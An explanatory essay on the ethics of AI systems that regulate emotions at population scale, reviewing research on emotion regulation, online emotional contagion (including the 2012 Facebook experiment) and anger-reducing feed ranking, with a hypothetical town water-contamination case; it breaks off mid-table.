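# AI systems that regulate the emotions of many people, and whether good intentions make this acceptable

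## What it means for an AI system to regulate many people's emotions

Psychologists use "emotion regulation" to mean influencing which emotions someone has, when they have them, and how they feel and show them. People do it to themselves, as when someone counts to ten before answering a rude email, and to each other, as when a parent distracts a crying child or a friend talks someone out of a rage. Companies and researchers now build it into software. A social platform's ranking formula can move angry posts up or down, a forum can prompt users to soften a comment before they publish it, and chatbots comfort people who are anxious or cannot sleep. A platform can try to calm several million people at once by changing a single setting.

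Many of the people who build these systems mean well. Whether that makes the systems acceptable is an ethical question, but the answer depends a good deal on what emotions are and how they can be changed.

### Emotion, mood and expression

In *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, the psychologist James Gross (1998) describes an emotion as a short-lived tendency to respond that arises when someone judges that a situation matters to them. An emotion usually has an object, such as the person or event someone is angry about. It includes a feeling, changes in the body such as a racing heart, and outward behaviour, called emotional expression, such as a facial expression, a tone of voice or an online post. Moods last longer and have a vaguer object, or none. Gross borrows a comparison from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which likens mood to climate and emotion to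 weather.

A calm face or a calm post is weak evidence that a person is calm, because what people express can differ from what they feel and how their bodies respond. In experiments that Gross reviewed, people who hid their reactions reported feeling less amusement or pride, but no less disgust or sadness, and their sympathetic nervous systems (which prepare the body for action) became more active.

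Emotion-reading software has the same problem, because its makers usually train it on the judgements of onlookers. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested how well such models predict speakers' own reports of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and activation (how calm or excited the person is). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models scored about 0.3 for valence and about 0 for activation on unscripted monologues. Valence scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers were talking about things of great significance to them, but a language model had rated the significance, which makes this finding somewhat less certain. Activation stayed hard to predict, which is a problem for preventing violence, where how agitated people are presumably matters more than how unpleasant their feelings are. Emotions are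 no easier to read in written messages. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service chats, the emotions participants reported and those outside readers saw in their messages agreed at only 0.21, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Online posts track the average mood of a crowd better than the moods of individuals. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2022) compared 268,128 mood reports, collected from readers of an Austrian newspaper over 20 days, with the tone of 452,013 posts on the newspaper's forum. The daily share of readers in a good mood and the average tone of the posts correlated at 0.93, while earlier studies that followed individuals had found only low to moderate correlations. Twenty days on one site is a short run, but the pattern also appeared on Twitter, though more weakly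 (0.63, or 0.90 after allowing for a day's delay). It is also to be expected, since many individual errors cancel out in an average. So a company can correctly detect a change in a town's mood and still be wrong about many of its residents.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues from this gap that the final say about what an emotion means belongs to the person who has it. Outside labels can never fully recover that meaning, and a high confidence score from the software is no evidence that it has done so. Inoshita also explicitly states the further premise this argument requires, that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover. Someone who accepts all of this might still think it permissible to change an emotion without claiming to know exactly what it means, which is how doctors treat pain.

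### Five places to intervene

In Gross's process model, an emotion develops in four steps. A person is in a situation, pays attention to some part of it, gives that part a meaning, and responds. The emotion can be regulated at each step. Gross counts five types of regulation because the first step allows two, choosing a situation and changing it. The everyday examples below are Gross's, and the last column applies the same idea to software.

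| Way in | In everyday life | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Taking another route to the shop to avoid a neighbour who tells offensive jokes | Hiding an enraging post so that the user never meets it |
| Situation modification | Persuading a neighbour to tone down a loud party | Getting the author of an insult to reword it before its target reads it |
| Attentional deployment | An infant looking away from something upsetting | Moving the post down the feed and pleasanter ones up |
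| Cognitive change, including reappraisal | Deciding that a failure at one goal was a success at another | Suggesting a kinder reading of the insult: perhaps the writer was frightened |
| Response modulation | Relaxation exercises, or stifling a laugh | Talking an agitated user through slow breathing |

Gross concedes that the boundaries are loose, and software blurs them further. For example, ranking a post two-hundredth in a feed has the same effect as hiding it if nobody scrolls that far.

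The model's first four ways of regulating an emotion act before the emotion has fully formed, and only the fifth acts afterwards. This timing matters more for ethics than it did for psychology because it affects whether people can tell that their emotions are being regulated. When a chatbot tells an upset person to breathe slowly, they know that they are upset and that the advice is meant to calm them. If a system instead hides a post that would have angered them, they feel no anger that might prompt them to ask who removed its cause.

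It also matters whether a regulator changes how someone sees a situation or only how they show their feelings. *How to Improve Others' Emotions* draws this contrast from conversations about people's stresses. Telling a student that this time they will know what the class expects of them offers a reappraisal. Telling someone after a break-up that they will regret feeling this way asks them to hide the feeling, and the researchers expected that to fail because the fear of being alone would remain. A forum assistant that softens a comment might lead the writer to see an opponent differently, or it might make the wording milder while the writer stays just as angry.

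Gross points out that we have to infer whether an emotion was regulated by comparing it with the emotion that would have occurred otherwise, and recommends caution about such inferences. A platform can make this comparison by giving two groups of users different feeds, but a user sees only one feed and has nothing to compare it with.

### When someone else does the regulating

In 1998 Gross wanted to keep the term "emotion regulation" for what people do to themselves, because he thought influencing others involves quite different motives and processes. Later psychologists used the term for both, calling regulation of one's own emotions intrinsic and regulation of another person's extrinsic. *Extrinsic Emotion Regulation* (Nozaki and Mikolajczak, 2019) defines the extrinsic kind as an action performed with the goal of influencing the course of another person's emotion. The goal may be to raise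 or lower any emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, but an effect produced without such a goal is not regulation. For example, if you turn up cheerful at a friend's house, not knowing that he has failed an exam, and your cheerfulness lifts his spirits, that is emotional contagion, because his emotion changed through exposure to yours.

The requirement of a goal is hard to apply to software. If a ranking formula maximises clicks and incidentally leaves a million people angrier, nobody has regulated their emotions on this definition, however bad the outcome, because nobody aimed to make them angry. *Digital Emotion Regulation* (Wadley et al., 2020) treats designing a tool with features intended to affect emotions as itself a form of extrinsic regulation. The goal then belongs to the designers, and there is no need to decide whether the software has goals of its own. A firm that discovers its formula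 is angering people and leaves it unchanged is a borderline case, because it knows about the effect but perhaps does not aim at it.

With chatbots, the software makes more of the decisions about how to regulate emotions. *ER-EDF* (2026), a framework for spoken dialogue systems, uses a later version of Gross's model, in which regulation is a cycle of identifying whether an emotion needs regulating, selecting a strategy, and carrying it out. Gross devised the cycle for people managing their own emotions. In the chatbot version, a company still sets the general aim, but the system determines, sentence by sentence, whether a user's sadness calls for comfort, a new perspective or no response.

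### Three kinds of system

Feed ranking automatically orders the posts on a social platform and determines what each user sees first. It typically uses signs of interest, such as clicks and time spent on a post, and it can also use a score for how angry the text is. Users asked for a feed when they signed up, but few asked for one that would make them calmer, and those who have one may not know it.

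A de-escalation assistant is meant to lower the intensity of a conflict or of one person's agitation, usually just before that person acts. Suzuki and Inaba (2025), in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, designed one for the platform X. When a user goes to share a post that scores high for anger, a pop-up window shows a pie chart of the emotions in the post, in most versions with a short message. One message invites the user to imagine followers smiling as they read, and another suggests taking an objective, analytical view. The user didn't ask for the window but can see it and can still share the post. The system detects anger in the post, which the user may not feel. Suzuki and Inaba designed it to reduce the sharing of disinformation, but a trigger based on anger alone would also respond to infuriating posts that are true.

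Mental health chatbots talk with people who have usually come for help. *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a chatbot can work, though its system was meant for everyday support, not treatment. Nineteen adults used it for two weeks. They typed or spoke about something that had happened, and a language model estimated how pleasant, aroused and in control they felt. It then chose from four of Gross's five types of emotion regulation strategy, leaving out situation selection. It suggested that one participant begin with the easiest part of a task, and that another weigh self-blame against the work they had already finished. Over 1,093 sessions, its first estimates of pleasantness correlated with users' own ratings at 0.68, but its estimates of arousal correlated at only 0.24. The system converted speech to text before analysing it, which removed the tone of voice. Users knew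 what the system was for and had agreed to it, which makes this kind the easiest of the three to defend. But their consent to help with one feeling doesn't extend to every feeling, and a person who wants to worry less at night may not want to become less angry.

### One policy, very many people

"Population scale" means that one policy applies to a very large number of people. A therapist with thirty patients judges each one separately, so a mistake about one patient doesn't affect the others. When a company misjudges which anger is dangerous, it makes the same mistake about everyone the policy covers.

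A single policy also won't suit everyone. Nozaki and Mikolajczak report that reappraisal, often a good strategy, works poorly against intense emotions and for people with low self-esteem, so a skilled regulator adapts to the person. A chatbot can adapt to some extent in conversation, but a feed that ranks all angry posts lower by the same amount doesn't adapt at all.

Some effects appear only in the aggregate. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), public crises have historically produced shared grief and outrage, which hold people together and push them towards civic action. If each person takes their distress to a personal AI system instead, that shared pressure may weaken, even if every conversation is kind and helpful. This is a conjecture. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point that does not depend on it: an emotional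 harm to a society can differ in kind from the harms to its members, so adding up what happened to each user would miss it.

### Harm, wrong and good intentions

A harm makes a person worse off. A wrong violates a claim that the person has on others, such as a claim to honest treatment or privacy. Harms and wrongs often occur together, but either can occur alone. A landlord who secretly reads a tenant's letters and reseals them wrongs the tenant, even if the tenant is no worse off and never finds out. A new bakery that takes half of an old bakery's customers harms the old bakery's owner but wrongs nobody.

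Ifländer and colleagues use "affective harm" to cover both setbacks to psychological wellbeing and undermined emotional autonomy, whether or not the person recognises it as harmful. Using one term for both makes sense for people designing safety tests, who want one list of everything to look for. It is less helpful for judging well-meant calming, where the hard cases involve someone who sleeps and feels better but may still have a complaint.

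A benevolent aim should likewise be separated from a beneficial result. The aim is benevolent if it is to benefit the person influenced, or others, rather than the influencer, and the result is beneficial if that aim succeeds. Nozaki and Mikolajczak give the example of a student who makes her groupmates anxious on the eve of a debating competition. She may want them to get good grades, or she may want one herself, and her groupmates would see the same behaviour either way. Similarly, when a platform ranks angry posts lower, users cannot tell from that alone whether it is protecting them or its advertisers. Gross also declined to assume that regulation is good or bad in itself, observing that the mental strategies that let doctors work steadily amid suffering can help people dehumanise an enemy and kill without distress.

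### The water case

In a hypothetical town of 40,000 people, residents learn that their water utility knowingly supplied them with contaminated water, and internal emails prove it. They are frightened for their children and justifiably furious with the managers. Three AI systems operate in the town. The companies behind them have no connection with the utility and want only to help.

(a) A social platform detects a surge of anger, and somebody has threatened the utility's staff. To prevent violence, the platform ranks angry posts about the water lower in every local feed, without telling anyone.

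(b) On the town's discussion forum, an assistant suggests gentler wording before people post. A man writes that the managers poisoned his children and knew they were doing it. The assistant suggests he say instead that he is worried about water quality and would like some answers. He can refuse, but he is tired and accepts. The new sentence is calmer, but it no longer accuses the managers.

At two in the morning, a woman who cannot stop thinking about what her daughter drank asks a chatbot to help her sleep. It takes her through a breathing exercise and points out that she can do nothing more until the clinic opens, and she falls asleep.

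The platform might prevent an assault. Or one of the posts it ranked lower might have listed the affected streets, so some families go on drinking from the tap for another day. The effect might also be too small for anyone to notice, even the people whose behaviour it changes. If 2 per cent of residents would have come to the next council meeting and a slightly calmer feed brings that down to 1 per cent, then 400 people stay at home, halving the attendance, and the other 39,600 residents do what they would have done anyway.

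Each company could truthfully say that it meant well and, in some versions of the story, that nobody was harmed. The question is whether the people who run such systems still wrong the residents whose emotions they regulate and, if they do so only in some cases, what distinguishes those cases.

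## Whether emotions spread from person to person online

A calmer feed might also calm people who don't use it. In the water case, a resident who sees fewer angry posts may write a milder one herself, and her brother in another city may read it and worry less. That depends on whether emotions can spread through text. Researchers have good evidence that emotional wording can spread this way, but much weaker evidence that feelings do.

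### Contagion and what resembles it

Emotional contagion, broadly defined, requires only that one person's emotion changes the emotion of someone exposed to it. An older, narrower definition, by the psychologist Elaine Hatfield and her colleagues, is that people automatically imitate each other's faces, voices and postures, and so come to feel alike. A written post has no face to imitate, so studies of social media need the broader definition. Under both definitions, the second person's feelings have to change. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on humans and other animals, illustrates this with yawning. Yawns spread from person to person, but this is usually thought to be imitation rather than emotional contagion, because a yawn need not come with any emotion.

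Suppose two friends in the town both post furiously about the water on the same evening. One may have caught the other's anger. But they may also be friends partly because both are quick to anger, since people tend to befriend others like themselves, a tendency researchers call homophily. Or both may have just read the utility's internal emails. Or the second friend may feel mostly tired, but have borrowed the first one's phrases because everyone in town is using them.

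*Multilevel Emotion Transfer on YouTube* (2019), a study of 2,083 video blogs, shows one way to separate contagion from homophily, by distinguishing the tone of a single video from the usual tone of its channel. A gloomy channel may attract gloomy viewers, but that would not explain why the same channel's audience writes gloomier comments under its gloomier videos. Those viewers may still be reacting to sad news in the video. An experiment does better because it randomly assigns what people see, so similar friends and shared events affect every group equally. But people may copy the wording they read without sharing the emotion, and an experiment can't rule this out unless it also measures what they feel.

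### The Facebook experiment of January 2012

In 2012, people saw their friends' Facebook posts mainly through the News Feed. From 11 to 18 January that year, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, soon published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* questioning whether those people had properly consented.

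Facebook ran two parallel experiments. In one it withheld some of the positive posts by a user's friends from the user's feed, and in the other some of the negative ones. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the type being withheld had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, a figure fixed for each user by their ID number. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear in the feed on another viewing. Direct messages were not affected.

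People might write differently just because their feeds contain fewer posts, so the researchers needed control groups whose feeds had shrunk by the same amount. Positive words appeared in 46.8 per cent of posts and negative words in 22.4 per cent, so withholding a tenth of the positive posts removes 4.68 per cent of the feed, while withholding a tenth of the negative ones removes 2.24 per cent. Each experiment therefore had its own control group, and Facebook dropped a matching share of posts at random from that group's feeds. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once during the week.

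The researchers then counted the words in these people's own posts, more than 122 million in all, and calculated what percentage of each person's words were positive and what percentage were negative. The groups had not differed in the week before the experiment. The table gives the differences from the control groups in percentage points, with the effect size (d), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals.

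| Posts withheld | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | up 0.06 (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 (d = 0.02) |

These changes are very small. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest change, 0.1 percentage points, meant about one fewer positive word for every five people. An effect size of 0.02 is hard to see in any individual. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone shown one user from each group would correctly guess which had the altered feed about 50.6 per cent of the time. Kramer and colleagues acknowledged that the effects were small but argued that they still mattered on a site of Facebook's size.

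Two of the published figures look like mistakes. The effect size of 0.001 doesn't fit the test statistic beside it, which implies about 0.01. The paper also gives the rise in positive words a p-value below 0.003, but the test statistic implies about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the feed had no effect.) Neither mistake changes the overall conclusion, but the second weakens one of the results that the paper's argument about imitation depends on.

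The altered feeds also changed how much people wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer.

### From words to feelings

In the experiment, Facebook chose the groups at random, so their members had equally like-minded friends and lived through the same week of news. The control groups' feeds had also shrunk by the same amount, so the emotional content of the missing posts must have caused the change in wording. Kramer and colleagues also concluded that people had unknowingly come to feel the same emotions as their friends, but nobody asked the users what they felt or whether they had noticed anything.

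Inferring feelings from word counts requires assuming that people who use more negative words on Facebook feel worse. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, tested this assumption by asking young adults repeatedly through the day how they felt. Across four studies, the participants' reported feelings and the emotion words they used on Facebook did not predict each other. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the same participants' posts were did predict how they felt, so the posts contained some information about feelings that the word counts did not capture.

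Newer evidence gives more support to word counts as a measure of emotion, though mostly for longer texts. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared several word lists with people's own reports of their emotions. For spoken stories about the best and worst events in people's lives, the measures of pleasant and unpleasant language correlated with self-reports at between 0.51 and 0.64. For written stories about rejecting someone, most of the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.20, and in ordinary video conversations between strangers there was no consistent relationship. The written stories averaged more than 300 words and the spoken ones more than 400. Posts in the 2012 Facebook experiment averaged about 40 words, and their writers had not been asked to describe an emotional event.

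Averages over large groups can track mood well even when individual posts do not, as Pellert and colleagues found with Austrian newspaper readers. A defender of the experiment could point out that it also compared averages over very large groups, but averaging cannot remove an error that the experiment itself introduces. If people adjust their wording to suit what their friends are posting, everyone in the group will shift the same way, and a larger sample will only measure that shift more precisely. Kross and colleagues found in simulations that larger samples produced significant relationships between emotion words and feelings, but in three of their six models the relationship ran in the wrong direction.

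Kramer and colleagues considered whether users were merely imitating each other. They pointed out that people used more positive words when negative posts were withheld, even though their feeds contained no new positive words to copy. This is a fair reply to the idea that users copy particular words, but it is less convincing against the idea that they match their posts to the general mood of their feed. A person whose friends seem to be having a good week may decide it is the wrong moment to complain about her landlord and post a holiday photograph instead, even though her own mood hasn't changed.

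Even if users' feelings did change, they may have been responding to the news in the posts rather than to the emotions expressed. An angry post about contaminated water also reports that the water is contaminated, which would make most readers angry even if the post were written neutrally. Kramer and colleagues argued that their users were responding to emotion, because bad news usually affects people more than good news, yet the two experiments had effects of similar size. This evidence is indirect at best. The distinction matters a great deal for the platform in the water case, because a system that hides angry posts to stop anger from spreading will also keep some facts from spreading.

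### Rain as a natural experiment

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) appeared three months before the Facebook experiment, and Kramer co-wrote both. The study covered English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 most populous American cities over 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012. It relied on rain to change users' emotions and did not alter anyone's feed.

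If two friends both write gloomy posts on the same day, their posts alone are not enough to tell who affected whom, or whether something else affected both. Rain helps because it changes what people write, but their posts don't affect the weather. The researchers first estimated how much rain in a city changed the posts of people who lived there. They then looked at the posts of those people's friends in cities where it was dry that day. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, cannot explain why someone turns gloomier on days when it rains in a friend's city. Economists call an outside influence used in this way an instrumental variable.

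A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19 per cent and increased negative ones by 1.16 per cent. Each additional negative post then led to 1.29 more negative posts among the writer's friends, and each additional positive post to 1.75 more positive ones. This is the basis for the study's summary that rain alters what about one to two other people express for every person it affects directly. A rainy day in New York, for example, produced an estimated 1,500 extra negative posts by New Yorkers and about 700 by their friends elsewhere.

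The figure of one to two people is a total over all of someone's friends. For a person with 150 friends, it amounts to roughly one extra post for every hundred of them. This is compatible with the tiny effects in the Facebook experiment, because each friend has a slight influence and people have many friends.

The method works only if rain in one city affects people in another solely through their friends' emotions. Coviello and colleagues checked that tomorrow's rain had no effect on today's posts, and that the results held up when they allowed for posts about the weather. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, is sceptical of the whole approach. Mellon reviewed 289 studies, found 194 variables that researchers had already linked to the weather, each a possible extra route, and calculated that many were strong enough to overturn existing results. For example, rain in New York might delay a flight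 that a friend in dry Chicago is waiting to meet, or keep New Yorkers indoors and online, where they message their friends more. The friend's posts would change even though no emotion had spread. Checking tomorrow's rain would not detect these effects, because they happen on the same day, and allowing for posts about the weather could miss a complaint about a late flight that doesn't mention it.

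The rainfall study counted words from the same lists as the Facebook experiment. It supports the claim that emotional expression spreads, using a quite different method, but like the experiment, it doesn't show whether the feelings themselves spread.

### Moral contagion

Researchers also use "contagion" for messages that people pass on. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that people on Twitter shared political messages about 20 per cent more for each moral-emotional word the messages contained. A word counted as moral-emotional if it appeared on both a list of moral terms and a list of emotional ones. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, by Burton, Cruz and Hahn, objects that standard significance tests and correlations are poorly suited to such noisy data.

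The finding has since held up in a much larger test, though the effect was smaller. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the study on 849,266 observations, after registering their plan in advance, and found 15 per cent more sharing per word. They then combined all the available data, 27 studies from five laboratories with 4.8 million observations, and found an increase of 12 per cent, with a plausible range of 6 to 19. Because the increases multiply, a message with three such words would get about 40 per cent more shares than one with none. The result also held when they classified the content with a language model instead of word lists.

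*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarises a common explanation in this literature, that moral and emotional language spreads because it signals which group someone belongs to and attracts attention, and because likes and ranking algorithms then promote it further. This can happen without the people who share a message feeling what its author felt. Someone may pass on a furious post because it infuriates them too, or because they want their friends to laugh at it.

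Readers may not believe the emotions they see online. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) reports six preregistered experiments on how people judge emotions about climate change in news articles, text messages and social media. Participants generally found emotional posts and quotations less authentic and less appropriate than more neutral ones. The experiments did not test whether participants caught the emotions, and sceptical people might still catch them. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a feed full of outrage makes the public outraged. If many readers discount the anger they see, hiding it will calm them less than a platform might hope, and may mainly reduce how many people the message reaches.

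### From chatbots to people

Chatbots complicate the definition of emotional contagion, which requires one person to catch an emotion that another person feels. A chatbot produces cheerful or sympathetic text whether or not it feels anything, so its influence on a user is at most something like contagion. If its designers meant it to cheer people up, that influence is extrinsic regulation.

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured that influence. They also asked people how happy they were, which the 2014 studies had not done. In their study, 334 people talked with a chatbot about assigned topics, such as gratitude or a time they had felt depressed, and 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot users reported being happier than the journal writers on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap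 was largest for the most unpleasant ones. The chatbot's tone followed the user's but was more positive in 90 per cent of cases. On unpleasant topics, users' messages became more positive as the conversation went on.

This result is consistent with people picking up the chatbot's positive tone, but also with other explanations. On pleasant topics, users' messages became slightly less positive over time, so some of the change may be users returning to their normal tone after starting on an assigned topic. Each conversation lasted about five minutes and each journal entry about one, so the chatbot's users had longer to recover from recalling something painful. A chatbot may also improve someone's mood through what it tells them, such as words of comfort or a good suggestion. The study gives good reason to think that the conversations left people feeling better than the journals did, but less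 reason to call the process contagion.

Users' emotions also influence chatbots' replies. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), an analysis of conversations with companion chatbots, found that the chatbots matched their users' dominant emotion far more often than chance would predict. When a user's message was strongly emotional, the reply tended to be more emotional too. So if a user and a chatbot both sound angry in a log, the chatbot may be mirroring the user. A chatbot that mirrors anger is unlikely to help much with de-escalation.

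The emotional tone of a conversation with a chatbot may also carry over to other people. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) told American supervisors to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while they worked on two tasks with it. The supervisors then wrote an email to a fictional subordinate who had forgotten to test a product and had no part in the conversation with ChatGPT. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it. The study reports no such difference from the neutral group, so blaming may have made people harsher, praising may have made them kinder, or both. The researchers had also assigned the tone, so the supervisors did not catch it from ChatGPT.

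### People who never used the system

Coviello and colleagues see a benefit in such spillovers. If better care makes a patient happier and the patient's friends happier too, the care is worth more than it seemed. Mistakes may spread in the same way, since a system that talks someone out of a justified worry may also reassure people who take their cue from that person. *The spread of mind*, a review of psychological contagion, calls contagion "morally neutral but ethically potent" because the same mechanisms can spread panic buying and acts of kindness.

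Affecting someone's mood without their permission is not wrong in itself, since people do it to each other all day. If the woman who fell asleep with the chatbot's help is in better spirits at breakfast, and this cheers up her sister, the sister has nothing to complain about. Her case would be different if the company had counted on the effect. If the platform worked out which residents had the most influence and made their feeds calmer in order to calm everyone else, it would be regulating the emotions of the whole town, including people who had never opened an account and so had no settings to change.

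The forum assistant affects outsiders more directly. When the man accepts the gentler sentence, his neighbours never read his accusation. This may leave them calmer even if emotions don't spread online, because they never received information that would have made them angry. Only the man agreed to the change, and most of his neighbours will never know there was an earlier version.

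## Feed ranking that lowers anger

The platform in the water case tries to make its feeds calmer only by reordering posts. Researchers have tried this on volunteers' feeds. Showing them fewer hostile posts made them slightly warmer towards their political opponents and, in one experiment, less angry while they scrolled. Nobody has yet shown that it makes people calmer or happier, or established what would happen if a platform did it to everyone.

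### Putting anger into the score

A ranking formula puts the highest-scoring posts first, and on most platforms the score mainly predicts engagement, such as clicks and replies. Twitter's formula in April 2023 combined ten such predictions, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A company that wants a calmer feed can subtract a penalty for anger:

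score = predicted engagement − λ × predicted anger

The company chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much engagement it will give up to avoid a given amount of anger. Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed:

| | Predicted engagement | Predicted anger | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

When λ is 0, anger doesn't affect the scores and post A ranks first. When λ is 0.5, post B ranks first, with a score of 0.65 to post A's 0.50. The order switches when λ is about 0.29, so an engineer who raises λ from 0.25 to 0.30 changes which post comes first. Users never see the value of λ.

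"Predicted anger" could mean the anger a post expresses or the anger it will cause, and these can differ a lot. A dry report that a utility hid its test results may infuriate people, while a rant about a referee may just amuse them. A company that wants calmer readers should care about the anger a post causes, but expressed anger is easier to detect. The formula also leaves out whether a post is true or useful, unless the company adds a term for that.

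### Anger in ordinary feeds

Setting λ to zero doesn't make a feed emotionally neutral, because posts that attract engagement are often angry. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's formula would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

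The tweets that Twitter's formula selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings) and made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier. For political tweets, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Readers felt more of every emotion the study measured, including happiness. The researchers had expected them to feel happier but less angry, since platforms test their formulas for whether users come back.

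When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown, users rated the political tweets that the formula chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets from accounts they followed. This is a good argument for changing the formula, since it suggests that some of the anger in people's feeds is there because it holds their attention and not because they value it.

Letting users decide has a drawback. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the tweets each user said they wanted, and it contained less anger and less partisan hostility. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, so attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers largely avoided this in a variant that favoured less hostile tweets when a user rated several equally. They had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them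 chosen for engagement, so a platform with many more posts to choose from might get a different result.

### Moving hostile posts down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's actual feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the final version in November 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that could reorder the posts in their feeds before they appeared.

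The researchers' software picked out the political posts, and a language model answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it expressed dislike of opposing partisans, support for partisan violence or distrust of people in general. A post counted as hostile if at least four answers were yes. None of the questions was about anger, so the experiment tested the effect of reducing partisan hostility, which often comes with anger but differs from it. Most angry posts about the water utility would probably not have counted as hostile, because they attack a company's managers rather than a political party.

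The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts down in one experiment and inserted extra ones in another, each with a control group whose feeds stayed the same. The software moved a post down by its position times its number of yeses times ten, so a post in third place with five yeses dropped 150 places. Half the participants looked at fewer than about 94 posts a day, so many of them would never have reached it. The team did not remove any posts, because of possible concerns about censorship, Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News. But participants with the calmer feeds still saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than their control group.

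The table shows the differences from the control groups, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Calm while scrolling | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The two experiments had opposite effects of similar size, which is reassuring. The effect on warmth is uncertain, though, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the calmer feeds. The extension showed its questions about emotions just after a hostile post appeared, or would have appeared, so the figures for sadness and the five-point drop in anger describe those moments and not the whole day.

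Participants became less angry but not calmer, which is possible because someone who isn't angry may still be bored, worried or tired. The effects on emotion did not appear in a survey the day after the experiment, so Piccardi and colleagues concluded that they were probably short-lived. But the survey asked participants how often they had felt various emotions on social media over the past week, and they may have forgotten brief moments of irritation.

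Overall, 74.2 per cent of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. The figure was 73.4 per cent among those with calmer feeds and 76.4 per cent in their control group, so people whose feeds had changed were hardly more likely to notice an effect. All participants had installed the software themselves and knew they were in a study. Users of a platform that reordered their feeds without telling them would have even less reason to suspect it.

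A single rule can also affect groups differently. About 34 per cent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds counted as hostile, compared with 29 per cent in Democrats' feeds, so the same penalty would lower the ranking of a larger share of the political posts Republicans see. The researchers found no significant difference between the parties in how much people's feelings changed.

### Five rankers over six months

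Ten days is too short to show whether people get used to a calmer feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' usual feeds with five alternative rankers, three of which came from a competition among researchers. All five were meant to show more constructive or informative content, and only one also moved hostile posts down.

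Across all five rankers, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other one. The rankers narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees, although this result alone falls just short of statistical significance. Participants seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by roughly the same amount.

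Well-being and support for partisan violence did not change. The second result matters for the water case because the platform calms people to prevent an assault. Supporting violence is different from committing it, and a ranker might stop a particular threat from spreading without changing anyone's opinion. Still, the experiment offers no evidence that a calmer feed makes people less willing to accept violence.

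Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index. The index covers whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The researchers also placed questions in participants' feeds asking whether reading the platform that day made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. They found no effect, but too few people answered for this to be strong evidence against the drop in anger that Piccardi and colleagues found.

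The rankers differed in what they did and perhaps in how well they worked. The table shows their effects in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less polarization or worse experiences, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Experiences |
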